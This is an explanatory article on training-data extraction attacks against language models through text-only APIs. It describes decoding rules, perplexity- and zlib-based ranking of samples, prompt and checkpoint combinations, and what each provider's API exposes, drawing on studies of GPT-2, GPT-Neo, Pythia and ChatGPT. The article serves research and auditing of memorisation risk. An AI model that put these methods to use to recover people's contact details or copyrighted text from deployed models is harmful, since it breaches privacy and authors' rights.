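# Extracting memorised training data from a language model through a text-only API

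## What a text-only attacker can see and control

Training data extraction means recovering passages of a language model's training text by sending queries to the model. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Most of what it learns is general, but it can also reproduce some passages word for word. *Training Data Extraction From Pre-trained Language Models* (Ishihara, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on the subject, starting from a 2021 attack in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences.

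Outsiders can use most of the strongest models only through an application programming interface (API), a service that accepts a prompt over the internet and returns a reply. The provider does not release the training text or the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker with text-only access can only send prompts and read the replies.

Several groups have a stake in how much a text-only attacker can recover. Text scraped from the web contains names, addresses and phone numbers, some of them already public. Extracting even the public ones can breach privacy under Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which Ishihara applies here. On this view, information carries the expectations of the setting where someone shared it, and passing it to a new recipient can violate them. Authors and publishers are concerned with copies of their work. *Estimating near-verbatim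 extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives both privacy and copyright as reasons to measure extraction, and its co-authors include two law professors, Mark Lemley and Daniel Ho. A court deciding whether a model holds a copy of a book will probably want to know how hard it is to extract the book. Providers need to know this about their own products too, and regulators are watching them. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority issued a statement against OpenAI over its handling of personal data.

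### How a model turns probabilities into text

A language model works in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is fixed; the Llama 1 models from Meta have 32,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_T(v)=\frac{\exp(\ell_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(\ell_u/T)}$$

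Here $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. A decoding rule uses these probabilities to pick one token. The software appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

The simplest way to choose each token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Greedy text tends to read unnaturally, as Ishihara notes, so most services draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

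Suppose the prompt is "The keys are on the" and, to keep the arithmetic small, the vocabulary has only five tokens. The chance of each token coming next would be:

| Decoding rule | table | floor | chair | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 50.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 73.4% | 18.3% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
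| Temperature 2 | 34.8% | 24.6% | 19.1% | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.8 | 55.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature squares every probability and rescales the results, which favours the most likely token; doubling it takes square roots instead, which makes the probabilities more even. In the last row, "table" and "floor" together reach 75%, short of the required 80%, so "chair" is included as well. Operators can combine the rules. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes commercial APIs with a general pipeline that applies temperature first, then the cut, then the rescaling, and in which greedy decoding is the case k = 1.

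Extraction depends on the probability of a whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.98, sampling produces the whole passage in about 36% of attempts; at 0.90 per token, it does so in about 0.5%. If top-k or top-p cuts off even one token of a training passage, repeating the query with the same prompt and settings will never produce that passage exactly. Greedy decoding and sampling can therefore give different results for the same memorised text.

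Beam search looks further ahead than any of these rules by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam, where greedy decoding keeps one. At each step it extends every partial text by every possible next token, adds the logarithm of the new token's probability to that text's running score, and keeps only the highest-scoring texts. In the example, a beam of two keeps both "table" (0.50) and "floor" (0.25). If the best token after "table" has probability 0.40, that path has probability 0.20. If the best token after "floor" has probability 0.90, that path has probability 0.225 and ranks higher. Greedy decoding would have missed it by choosing "table" at the first step.

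### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a training passage if it gives that passage a much higher probability than comparable text it never saw. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage, and a model can memorise passages that nobody ever extracts. The comparison matters because a model will find a stock legal disclaimer easy to predict whether or not any particular copy of it was in the training data.

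Ishihara classifies several ways researchers have tried to measure memorisation. In Carlini and colleagues' first definition, a model has memorised a string if some prompt makes the model output it and the string occurs at most k times in the training data. Taken literally, this allows a prompt that contains the string and asks the model to repeat it. A later definition by the same group prevents this by fixing the prompt. The tester gives the model a chosen number of tokens that come immediately before the string in the training data, then checks whether greedy decoding returns the string. Counterfactual memorisation is stricter and comes closest to what people mean by the word. It compares how well a model predicts a passage when trained with and without it. But this requires training a great many models, thousands by one estimate that Ishihara reports, and nobody outside a provider could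 do that for a commercial system.

Most experiments use the later version. They split a training passage in two, prompt the model with the first part (the prefix), and look for the second part (the suffix) in the reply. Each part is commonly 50 tokens long, or roughly 35 to 40 English words. Some tests count only exact matches, while others also accept near-copies.

An attacker can try to extract a particular passage or any memorised text. Liu and colleagues count targeted extraction as successful only if the model outputs the suffix that belongs to the chosen prefix, and untargeted extraction as successful if it outputs any sequence of the required length from anywhere in the protected text. A prompt such as "Bob's phone number is", one of Ishihara's examples, begins a targeted attack. Generating thousands of pages and searching them for anything that looks copied is an untargeted attack.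 Untargeted extraction is easier to achieve but harder to verify, because it is not obvious from fluent text which sentences the model composed and which it copied.

### Tests that hold the text and attacks that do not

Published extraction rates come from two kinds of experiment, and a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge the risk. In the first, the tester has the training text and prompts the model with the true prefix. In the second, the attacker has no copy of the text and must prompt with snippets from the web or with nothing. Liu and colleagues treat results from the first kind as upper estimates of risk and results from the second as lower estimates.

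A tester who has the true prefix can prompt the model with it, which is the best method known for extracting the suffix and one an ordinary attacker would lack. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small, openly available OpenAI model, after it had been further trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Prompts tuned by an optimisation procedure took hundreds of times more queries and barely did better than the plain 50 tokens that came before the target. An attacker without the text finds only what their prompts happen to bring up. Another attacker with different prompts or more money might find more, so a low count from such an attack is weak evidence that the model has memorised little.

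Calling the result an upper bound still needs some caution. Most such tests use a fixed-length prefix and one decoding rule, usually greedy, and query the model once. Liu and colleagues argue that each of these choices can cause a test to miss passages that a better-equipped attacker would extract. In their results, prompting with the full preceding text worked slightly better than using a 100-token prefix. These tests therefore give the attacker a favourable prompt but restrict the decoding and the number of attempts.

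How realistic the upper estimate is depends on the text. For a private email, it assumes that the attacker has already read half the email. For a published novel, it assumes almost nothing, because anyone can buy the book. A novelist checking whether a chatbot can recite chapter three is in the same position as the tester. Ishihara points to cases in between, such as news articles whose opening paragraphs are free and whose remaining text is behind a paywall. An attacker can use the free opening as the prefix and try to extract the paywalled text as the suffix.

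People testing a model for memorised text differ in whether they already have that text and whether they can see the model's probabilities. The provider has both. A novelist has the text of their own book but, for many current models, can't see the probabilities. A stranger looking for other people's data may have neither.

### What commercial APIs expose

Ishihara distinguishes three levels of access for an attacker without the weights: probabilities for every token, probabilities for the top few, and the output text alone. In 2023, the ChatGPT website and the translation service DeepL gave users only the text. Developer APIs have usually given more access. Some return logprobs, which Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines as the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, and many have let developers set the temperature, top-k or top-p.

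In April 2026 Liu and colleagues listed GPT-5 as offering neither token probabilities nor control over decoding, Claude as offering only decoding control, and GPT-4 and Gemini as offering decoding control and the probabilities of the top 20 tokens. By late November, each provider's own documents described more limited access.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and logprob settings from a request unless its reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so a developer using them gets only text and cannot control the decoding. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it. OpenAI set the same condition for GPT-5.2, according to guidance quoted in a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 not working with reusable prompts in responses api*.

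At Anthropic, the change removes the only control that Liu and colleagues credited to Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Non-default values already caused an error on the older Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* say they also do so on the small Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. The notes also show that Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, still accepted custom settings in November. Fable 5.2 also rejects prefill, which let a developer write the opening words of the model's reply for the model to continue. Prefill was the closest a chat interface came to plain continuation of a text, which the prefix-and-suffix test assumes.

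Google's API accepts a custom temperature, top-k or top-p for Gemini 3.6 Flash but ignores it, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. A researcher who set the temperature to zero would get no error message and could wrongly assume the outputs were greedy. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reproduces an error message stating that the model does not support them. The Gemini 2.5 models were due to retire on 16 October 2026, according to Google's *Vertex AI release notes*.

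| Model | Token probabilities | Decoding control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Top 20 | Yes | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-4 and others through Microsoft's Azure | Top 5 | Yes | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-5 | None | No | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | No | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI, November 2026 |
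| Claude, earlier models | None | Yes | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None | No | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Gemini, earlier models | Top 20 | Yes | Liu and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | None, by a user's report | No; custom values ignored | Google and J_Kvt, 2026 |

Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each have a separate guide to their API changes. Some older, more open interfaces remain. OpenAI's API reference still listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in August 2026.

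Providers may not have made these changes to prevent extraction, but the effect on an attacker is the same. OpenAI's restriction applies exactly when the model reasons before answering, so it looks more like a consequence of how reasoning models work than a privacy measure. Liu and colleagues based their risk estimates on a user who controls the decoding and sees some probabilities, which they called a realistic setting. That is still true of some models on sale, but not of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

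### What the attacker loses without probabilities

The clearest loss for a text-only attacker is beam search, which needs the probabilities of the candidate next tokens for each partial text in the beam at every step. The API returns only a finished reply, without probabilities. The attacker can instead send the same prompt many times and collect the replies. This works well for strongly memorised passages, since a suffix with a 36% chance of appearing will turn up about once in three attempts, but it works badly for a suffix with a one-in-a-million chance, even if that suffix is far more probable than any other text of the same length.

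A text-only attacker also cannot score a known passage, because the model will mostly write something else and its reply does not show how likely the passage was. A tester with access to the probabilities can do this without generating any text, by feeding in the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each actual next token. Cooper and colleagues point out that this gives the exact extraction probability in a single pass through the model. An API that returns the top 20 tokens and their probabilities allows this only where every token of the passage ranks in the top 20.

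To estimate how likely the model is to produce a passage, a text-only attacker has to sample repeatedly and count successes. According to Cooper and colleagues, if the true probability is 1%, an experimenter needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 300 queries with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token reply would cost 72 cents, and 100,000 would cost $240. These costs are for one passage and exclude any charge for reasoning that the model may do first.

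Hiding the model's output probabilities seems to hinder auditors more than attackers who want one particular passage. An auditor needs a measurement for each of thousands of passages, whereas an attacker who would recognise the passage on sight needs to extract it only once. Hiding the probabilities also hinders attackers searching for unknown text, because they have to decide which outputs are memorised copies. Researchers have commonly done this by ranking outputs by the probability the model assigns them, which a text-only API doesn't return.

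## GPT-2 in 2021: generating text and picking out the memorised parts

Ishihara found that most later studies of training data extraction follow a procedure from *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), which appeared at USENIX Security in 2021. The attacker generates a large amount of text from the model, ranks the outputs by signs of memorisation, and checks the highest-ranked ones.

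The attack targeted the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Both the model and the pages were public, which limited the harm from anything the attack extracted. OpenAI had never released the dataset itself, so the researchers could not accidentally tune the attack to it.

Carlini and colleagues looked for the few passages that GPT-2 predicted unusually well. There was some reason to expect the attack to fail, because many researchers linked memorisation to overfitting, in which a model predicts its training text much better than new text. GPT-2 hardly overfitted. Its average prediction error was only about 10% lower on training text than on test text, but a small average difference doesn't rule out memorisation of individual passages.

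### The k-eidetic definition

The k-eidetic definition is the earlier of the two described above, in which some prompt makes the model output a string that is rare in the training data. Carlini and colleagues put the condition on the prompt more exactly. A string $s$ of $N$ tokens is extractable if, for some prompt $c$, it is the most probable continuation of its length:

$$s=\arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

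where $f_\theta(s'\mid c)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence $s'$ after the prompt. Nobody can search every sequence of that length, so in practice an ordinary decoding rule stands in for the exact maximum. The limit $k$ counts the training examples that contain the string, however often it occurs within each one. For GPT-2 an example is a whole web page. A string that occurs 300 times on one page and nowhere else therefore still has $k=1$. Low values of $k$ are the worrying ones. A model that recites a software licence has seen it on thousands of pages, whereas a model that recites a phone number from a single page has kept something that few people would expect it to keep.

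### Generating the samples

In their first attempt, the researchers gave GPT-2 only a marker that opens a new document and generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each, using top-k sampling with k = 40. They then read the samples to which the model assigned the highest likelihood. These included the full text of the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site, but everything they recognised as memorised had probably occurred many times in the training data. The samples also repeated one another, and several hundred were copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines.

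To get more varied text, they built two more sets of 200,000 samples. One used a temperature that fell from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens. At temperature 10, a token that was 17 times as likely as another becomes only about a third more likely, so the samples start very differently from one another. If the temperature stayed that high, the model would soon stray from any memorised passage it had begun. The other set used prompts of 5 to 10 tokens taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

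### Ranking them

Perplexity is the basic ranking signal. If $p_1,\ldots,p_n$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the $n$ tokens of a text, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

$$\mathcal{P}=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2; at 0.98 it is 1.02. Memorised text should have a low perplexity, but so does plenty of other text. GPT-2 gives high probability to the numbers from 1 to 100, and to a short phrase repeated over and over.

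The better signals therefore compare GPT-2's perplexity with another measure of how predictable the text is. One such measure is the perplexity of a smaller GPT-2 model. Both models predict a counting sequence well, but the smaller one has less capacity to memorise, so a rare passage that only the large model predicts well may be memorised. Another is how much zlib, a file-compression program, can shrink the text. Zlib shrinks repetitive text a lot, so text that it cannot shrink much but GPT-2 predicts well is a good candidate. A third signal compares GPT-2's perplexity on the text and on a lowercase copy, since a memorised headline is easy to predict only with its original capitals. The last signal is the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch, which helps find a copied passage inside ordinary text.

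Three sets of samples and six signals gave 18 combinations. For each combination, the researchers took 100 samples from the top 1,000, about a third of them from the top 100, and removed near-duplicates. For each sample, one of four authors searched Google for an exact match. OpenAI then checked all 1,800 against the training data and confirmed 604 distinct memorised samples, or 33.5%. The table shows how many of the 100 samples from each combination were memorised.

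| Ranking signal | No prompt | Decaying temperature | Web prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Compared with lowercase copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Distinct memorised samples, all signals | 191 | 140 | 273 |

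Every signal in the table needs the target model's token probabilities. An attacker can run zlib or a small model locally, but that supplies only one side of the comparison. The lowercase signal needs still more access, because the attacker must get probabilities for text that the model did not write. Carlini and colleagues' "black-box" attacker has more access than a text-only attacker, because it can compute the probability of any sequence. They called this level of access highly realistic, with GPT-3's API as their example.

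The zlib comparison's apparent advantage here depends on the task. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) compared 11 signals for targeted extraction on GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model with public training data. They gave the model 1,000 true prefixes, generated 20 candidate suffixes for each, and used each signal to choose one. Plain likelihood gave the exact suffix for 50.8% of prefixes, zlib for 50.1%, the lowercase comparison for 43.7% and the best signal for 51.0%. Zlib probably had no advantage because all 20 candidates continue the same passage, so there are few loops and counting sequences to weed out. Even with the best signal, nearly half of the top-ranked guesses were wrong, and the benchmark's makers had chosen passages that are fairly easy to extract.

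### What GPT-2 had memorised

Much of the recovered text was unremarkable. News accounted for 109 of the 604 samples, log files and error reports for 79, and licences and terms of use for 54. But 46 samples named private individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One included a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

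The attack recovered the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one training document, and an 87-character random string that occurred 10 times, all within a single document. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from its original web page, and it sometimes combined unrelated pieces of memorised text. One sample attributed a real 2013 murder to a victim of a 2016 nightclub shooting.

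The researchers tested how often a string must occur in the training data for GPT-2 to memorise it, using a page that listed Reddit links, some of them many times. In 10,000 samples, the largest GPT-2 produced every link they tested that occurred 33 times or more, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest GPT-2 produced none of the links in the same test.

The count of 604 is a poor measure of how much GPT-2 memorised in total, since the researchers checked only 1,800 of 600,000 samples. The prompts also limited the count. When the researchers reused the web prompts behind the 273 samples in the last column, none reliably gave the same passage again, but nearly all of the passages came back with high probability once the prompt included everything that preceded them. The wording of a prompt can also make a large difference, as it did with the digits of pi. Given "3.14159", greedy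 decoding produced 25 correct digits, and a method similar to beam search that needs the model's probabilities produced 500. Changing the prompt to "pi is 3.14159", which anyone with text-only access can do, let greedy decoding alone produce 799.

### Picking out memorised text without probabilities

A text-only attacker can generate the samples in the same way but cannot rank them, and most samples contain nothing memorised. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated a billion tokens with GPT-2 from five-token Wikipedia prompts. They found that 0.135% of the tokens were in a run of at least 50 that also appeared in a large collection of web text. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 100 unranked samples of 256 tokens would contain such a run, compared with 67 in 100 for the best ranking above. The comparison is rough,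 because the collection misses some training text and the earlier study accepted shorter matches, but it suggests that ranking makes a chosen sample something like a hundred times more likely to contain memorised text.

#### Looking the text up

The simplest substitute is to search the web for the outputs. This works without probabilities, but Carlini and colleagues searched by hand, and only after ranking had narrowed the outputs to 1,800.

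Searching a downloaded corpus removes the manual work. Nasr and colleagues merged four public training datasets into 9 TB of text and built a 45 TB index that finds exact matches quickly. The whole evaluation, covering many models, took three weeks on one very large machine. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from quotations, news articles written after the datasets were complete shared no run longer than 25 tokens with them, and the researchers doubled that length to be safe.

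For GPT-2 this found 165,628 different 50-token sequences. That count is not directly comparable with the 604 samples because the sequences overlap, so a copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them. About 1.35 million of the billion tokens were copied, enough for at most 27,000 separate 50-token passages. Even so, Nasr and colleagues make a good case that the 2021 attack worked far better than anyone could verify by hand.

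Sampling misses much of the memorised text, though. With another open model, GPT-Neo 6B, they generated several hundred billion tokens and recovered only about 35% of the test passages that the model had completed when given the true prefix. They also recovered 618 passages that the true-prefix test had missed.

Neither kind of lookup finds everything. Of 494 outputs from their later attack on ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues found 150 by searching the web by hand and only 70 in the 9 TB corpus. More seriously, lookup can confirm only text that is already public. If a model had trained on private emails, this attacker could not tell a genuine email from an invented one, because neither would return a match. A ranking based on probabilities can also pick out private text, though it produces false positives.

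#### Estimating the probabilities from text

Repetition is the other clue, because a model that produces the same unusual passage in many samples has probably memorised it. *Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) scores a text by prompting the model with the first half, drawing many continuations, and measuring how much their wording overlaps with the real second half. An attacker could score the model's own outputs the same way. Looking only for repeats in the original samples would take less computation, but it favours text that was common in training, like the Vaughn Live guidelines. It would also have missed most of the text recovered from ChatGPT, where over 93% of the strings appeared just once.

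Other methods estimate the probabilities one word at a time. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes PETAL, which measures how close in meaning the model's output is to the actual text at each position. It converts that closeness into a probability, using a relationship learned from an open model whose probabilities are visible, and produces a substitute for perplexity. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) also estimates word probabilities from generated text. Words are the natural unit because, as *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out, a text-only attacker cannot see how the model divides a text into tokens.

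An estimated perplexity can in principle replace the true one in any of the six signals, but it is less exact and much more expensive. With one query per token, scoring 200,000 samples of 256 tokens would take about 51 million queries. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, generating the samples would cost about $2,000 and scoring them about $54,000, before any discount for repeated input. An API that returned the probability of each generated token would give the true perplexity at no extra cost.

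### What probabilities add to generation

Probabilities can also guide generation. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, argue that greedy decoding leaves about 90% of training text unexplored. A model may rank all but one or two tokens of a passage first, but greedy decoding departs from the passage at the first exception.

They measure this by giving the model the true text up to each position and counting the misses, which are positions where the real next token does not rank first. They tested 7,000 training passages from seven kinds of text on Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, with prefixes of more than 100 tokens and suffixes of 10. On average, 10.5% of suffixes had no misses, 8.2% had one, 10.6% had two and the rest had three or more. Computer code considerably raises the average for suffixes with no misses, which was 44.2% for GitHub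 and 1.3% for medical papers.

The 90% figure shows how much training text greedy decoding fails to reproduce, but not how much of it the model memorised. Chen and Shokri count every suffix with at least one miss as partly memorised, even if the model missed most of its tokens. They report no counts for text the model had never seen, though a competent model will correctly guess several tokens out of ten in any ordinary English sentence.

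Their method, membership decoding, needs three things besides the true prefix. The API must return the 20 most probable next tokens with their probabilities, it must let the attacker choose which token to continue from, and the attacker must have a reference model that divides text into the same tokens. They used Pythia 70M, a hundredth of the size. At each step the method scores every candidate token $v$ by

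$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{2\,P_{\text{target}}(v)}{1.5\,P_{\text{ref}}(v)+0.5}$$

and takes the highest. Suppose the target model gives a common word 0.45 and the true training token 0.40, while the reference model gives them 0.50 and 0.05. Greedy decoding takes the common word. The scores are 0.72 and 1.39, so membership decoding takes the training token. The constant 0.5 stops the method from jumping to very unlikely tokens that the reference model happens to find even less likely. A plain ratio of the two probabilities has no such protection, and it recovered almost nothing.

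The gain is small. On Pythia 6.9B the method recovered 9.1% of the suffixes with one miss and 0.2% of those with two, averaged over the seven kinds of text. It also lost some suffixes that greedy decoding gets right, because the correction sometimes rejects a correct token. When each kind of text is weighted by its own counts, the method gains about 0.8 percentage points over greedy decoding and loses about 1.0, so used alone it recovers slightly less. An attacker who ran both methods would raise the total from 10.5% to about 11.3%, but would have to decide which answer to believe whenever the two disagreed.

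Chen and Shokri also tried drawing ten samples and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity, which did about as well as their own method. A text-only attacker can draw the ten samples but can't compute their perplexity to choose between them. So the missing probabilities matter to this attacker mostly when picking out the memorised text, after generating it.

When greedy decoding chose the wrong token, the true one was among the 20 most probable tokens in only 72% to 82% of cases, depending on the kind of text. The recoverable share fell further as Chen and Shokri reduced the number of tokens returned, and they suggest returning only the most probable token as a defence.

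## Changing the prompt: experiments on open models

An attacker with text-only access can still choose the prompt. Researchers mostly use open models with public training data to measure how much that choice matters.

### Longer prefixes

A longer prefix can extract much more memorised text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran the prefix-and-suffix test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 GB of web pages, books, code and other text. They used greedy decoding and a 50-token suffix. The model with 6 billion weights returned the exact suffix for 33% of passages with a 50-token prefix and for 65% with a 450-token prefix. These figures apply only to their sample, which they deliberately filled with text that the Pile repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. They estimated that the model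 had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

To check whether a longer prefix simply makes any text easier to guess, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was not trained on the Pile. Averaged over all prefix lengths, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a longer prefix exposes more text only where there is more memorisation to uncover, so lengthening the prompt is not enough to extract an arbitrary passage. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that longer prompts uncovered more memorised 50-token suffixes but helped less with four-token names such as "United States of America", which probably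 need no special prompt.

Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three newer models that follow instructions on a random sample of 50,000 web passages from the Pile. They computed the probability each model gave to the true 32-token suffix, instead of generating text. A passage counted as extractable if that probability was above about one in nine million. The table shows how many passages met this threshold.

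| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 318 | 593 | 858 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 131 | 390 | 645 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 69 | 321 | 617 |

Even the largest count is under 2% of the sample, and the threshold is generous. It implies millions of attempts, which Satvaty and colleagues call a realistic budget. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, nine million queries for one passage would cost about $14,000.

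The counts include passages that passed the threshold only when another document came before the prefix, as happens when a chatbot looks something up before replying. This extra text mostly pushed borderline passages below the threshold, though it lifted a few above it. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable either way, and the extra text mattered less as the prefix got longer. The chat template, the set of markers that a chat model expects around each message, had a substantial effect. Putting the prefix inside the template lowered measured memorisation in every model at every prefix length. Customers of a chat service usually cannot avoid the template.

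### Many prompts for one passage

These tests give each passage one prompt of each length. More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025), in *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, asked how much an attacker gains by trying several prompts and several models and keeping every success. For a prompt $p$ and its true continuation $x$, they define

$$\text{CDM}(p,x)=\max_{i,j}\;\mathbb{1}\big[\text{Gen}_i(F_j(p))=x\big]$$

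where $\text{Gen}_i$ is one of the models, $F_j$ is one way of altering the prompt, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the output matches exactly and 0 otherwise. A passage counts if any combination succeeds. The composite rate therefore can't be lower than the best single rate, and the experiments measure how much higher it is.

More and colleagues used the Pythia models, which come in several sizes, all trained on the Pile in the same order. The developers also released 154 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. More and colleagues drew 100,000 sequences at random from the first 100,000 training steps and tested only later checkpoints, so every checkpoint had already been trained on every sequence. They split each sequence in the middle. In the standard setup, the 6.9-billion-weight model was given the 50 tokens before the split and had to reproduce the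 50 after it exactly. They repeated parts of the work on OLMo 7B, another open model with public training data.

Longer prompts extracted more on average, but combining the results from ten prompt lengths extracted clearly more than using only the longest, 500 tokens. Some passages came out with a short prompt but not with a long one, which the researchers call churn. Anyone who has the 500-token prompt can make the shorter ones by deleting text, so extracting the extra passages requires no new information.

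Other experiments deliberately corrupted the prompts. Masking or deleting a few random tokens inside the prompt cut extraction sharply, which suggests that extraction depends heavily on keeping the original text unbroken. Adding random digits or letters before the prompt reduced extraction less and recovered more passages that the clean prompt had missed. Overall, minor changes to the prompt extracted over 20% more data.

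A handful of prompts will not produce a 50-token exact match with ordinary prose by luck. But the count does include any number sequences and similar text that a model could complete without having seen it.

### Several versions of the same model

Checkpoints made a bigger difference than prompts. Combining the passages extracted from several checkpoints of the same model gave more than 1.5 times the extraction rate of any single checkpoint. Later checkpoints did better on average, but each one produced some passages that no other did. The same was true of model size. The 6.9-billion-weight model produced many passages that the 12-billion-weight one did not, and dropping the largest model from the combination barely lowered the total. Varying any two of prompt length, model size and checkpoint gave two to three times the standard setup's rate. Varying all three raised it further, with diminishing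 gains.

A test on personal information showed a similar gain. More and colleagues found 2,000 pieces of personally identifiable information in the Pile, cut each sentence off just before the item, and counted a success if the item appeared anywhere in the next 100 tokens. The best single setup succeeded for 22.2% of items, all model sizes together for 31.0%, and all checkpoints together for 33.1%. The test is loose because a famous name, or one already in the prompt, would count as a success, and there was no comparison with items the models had never seen.

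Commercial providers sell several sizes and successive versions of their models, but they withdraw old versions, and the models differ more than Pythia checkpoints do. The Pythia checkpoints were trained on the same data in the same order, and More and colleagues acknowledge that real model families may not be. They suggest that providers could shuffle the training text and divide it differently for each model, which would make it harder to combine results.

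None of these extraction experiments used a commercial model. The paper has a case study on closed-source models, but it reports results for Llama 2 70B, whose weights are public. The case study tests whether the model can pick the genuine passage from a book out of four options, three of them paraphrases. Combining passages of different lengths raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed books and false alarms, from 0.67 to 0.78. The test can help show that a book was in the training data, but it recovers no text.

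### What the extra attempts cost

More and colleagues measured compute in units of one attack on the 1.4-billion-weight model with a 100-token prompt. Compute rises in proportion to model size and to the square of prompt length, so an attack on the 12-billion-weight model with a 500-token prompt takes about 214 units. For a fixed compute budget, the best combination of less demanding setups extracted more than always choosing the most demanding one available, even when that setup used the whole budget.

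This result is less useful to an attacker than it looks, because the search found the best combination by counting how many known passages each one extracted. An attacker without the training text would have to choose a combination in advance, perhaps from results on a similar open model.

The cost formula also fits people who run models on their own hardware rather than API customers, who pay by the token. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices, a 50-token reply costs 0.24 cents with a 50-token prompt and 0.6 cents with a 500-token prompt, an increase of 2.5 times rather than the 100 times the formula gives. An API customer who has the longer text therefore has little reason to use less of it.

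### Deduplicated training data

Developers often remove repeated text from training data because models memorise it more. The makers of Pythia trained a second set of models on a deduplicated Pile, so More and colleagues could run the same attacks on both sets. Deduplication lowered the extraction rate, but combining setups still raised it substantially. In a 2024 version of their paper, More and colleagues report that all the variations combined extracted about as much from the deduplicated models as the best single setup did from the standard models. A developer who tested only one setup before and after deduplicating would therefore overestimate the protection.

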